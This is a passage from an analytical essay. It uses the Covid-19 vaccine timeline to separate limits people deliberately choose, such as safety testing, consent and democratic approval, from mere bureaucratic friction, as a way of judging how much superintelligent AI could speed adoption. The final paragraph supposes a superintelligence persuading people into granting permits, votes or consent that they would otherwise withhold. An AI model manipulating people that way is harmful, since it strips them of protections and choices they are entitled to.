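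Expert-level AI might therefore be enough to start a race between countries. Superintelligence could intensify the race, especially if it brought a military advantage, but its greater danger would also give governments a stronger reason to agree on common limits. If a country gets ahead by skipping safety tests, part of its lead comes only from taking risks that other countries have chosen not to take.

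### What the Covid-19 vaccines shortened

The usual example of fast regulatory change is the development of Covid-19 vaccines. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Moderna's received emergency authorisation in the US less than a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published on 11 January 2020.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 days |
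| Making the first doses and preparing to test them | 13 January to 16 March | 9 weeks |
| Early trials, until Phase 3 began | 16 March to 27 July | 19 weeks |
| Phase 3, until Moderna applied for authorisation | 27 July to 30 November | 18 weeks |
| Regulatory review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 days |

Most of the time saved would otherwise have passed without any testing. Moderna started each phase before the previous one had finished. The US government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, which risked wasting the money but made doses available as soon as the vaccine succeeded. Regulators gave the application priority and accepted less follow-up than they would want for full approval. Researchers recruited 30,000 people in three months, which is far easier in a pandemic than for a rare disease.

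The rest of the waiting was much harder to avoid. Participants received two doses four weeks apart, and the US regulator wanted safety data on half of them for at least two months after the second dose. Together, these took up about 13 of the 18 weeks in Phase 3. Researchers also had to wait for participants to catch the virus. By the end of November, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill. If infections had been a tenth as common, collecting that many cases would have taken about ten times as long.

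The case is good evidence that rules can change within months. It gives little reason to think that greater intelligence would have helped much once the pandemic began, because design took only two of the 342 days. The designers could work that fast because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and learning to deliver mRNA into cells. A superintelligence might have shortened those years, and might have designed a vaccine that needed only one dose. Expert-level AI could have helped with paperwork and planning. Running the phases in parallel took money and political will, which the emergency supplied but AI wouldn't necessarily bring in ordinary times.

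Adoption of Covid vaccines was also uneven. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In rich countries with plenty of doses, millions of people refused them.

### Chosen limits and mere friction

Deliberately infecting volunteers could have sped up the vaccine trials by showing within weeks whether a vaccine worked. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part, but Britain didn't approve the first such study until 2021, and that study didn't test a vaccine. Early in the pandemic, doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and many ethicists thought the risk was too great. Others thought far more people would die because of the delay. They disagreed about which risks people may take, even with consent. A smarter system couldn't have settled that disagreement, but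 it could have reduced the risk to volunteers by finding a good treatment first.

People impose limits like this one because they value what the limits protect, such as a patient's right to refuse, evidence that a drug is safe, or a vote on how to spend public money. Evading these limits may do harm even if output rises. Other delays, such as a form that sits in an office for six months, protect nobody, and removing them is a gain.

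Many rules require both useful study and idle waiting. An environmental review may involve a month of useful study and three years in a queue. For Covid vaccines in 2020, regulators kept the large placebo-controlled trial and the two months of safety data, but cut the idle time between phases. The trials were still too small to reveal every danger. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused a clotting disorder in roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 people, and doctors noticed it only after millions had received the vaccine. A trial with 15,000 vaccinated people would have had at most about a one-in-four chance of including a single case. Skipping more of the testing would have saved time but left regulators knowing less about the vaccines' risks.

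Fukuyama's list of obstacles also mixes the two kinds. The water gangs are criminals, and few people would object to a plan that defeated them. Torn-up streets are a real disruption, which better engineering could reduce by laying pipes without open trenches. But residents are entitled to decide whether better water is worth a higher bill, and an elected government is entitled to spend money on schools instead of pipes. The next table gives a rough judgement of how much superintelligence could loosen each kind of limit.

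| Limit | An acceptable way to loosen it | What superintelligence adds to expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and queues | More competent staff | Very little |
| Learning and reorganisation | AI that works like a colleague | Something, where the important knowledge is unwritten |
| Conflicts over who pays | Compensation, or a cheaper and less disruptive plan | Potentially a lot, if a new design removes the cause of the conflict |
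| Safety testing | Better evidence, sooner | Potentially a lot, though people would find its designs harder to check |
| Consent and democratic approval | Better information for the people who decide | Little that would count as a gain |

Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is as much a recommendation as a prediction. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. Their forecast of decades is therefore less secure, because people could decide to remove those limits. They also concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

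Superintelligence might differ most from expert-level AI in its ability to persuade people. If Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how persuasive AI can be, a superintelligence could get a permit, a vote or a patient's signature that an expert-level system couldn't. In the growth models this would look like removing a bottleneck, but the people persuaded would lose the protection that the bottleneck gave them.
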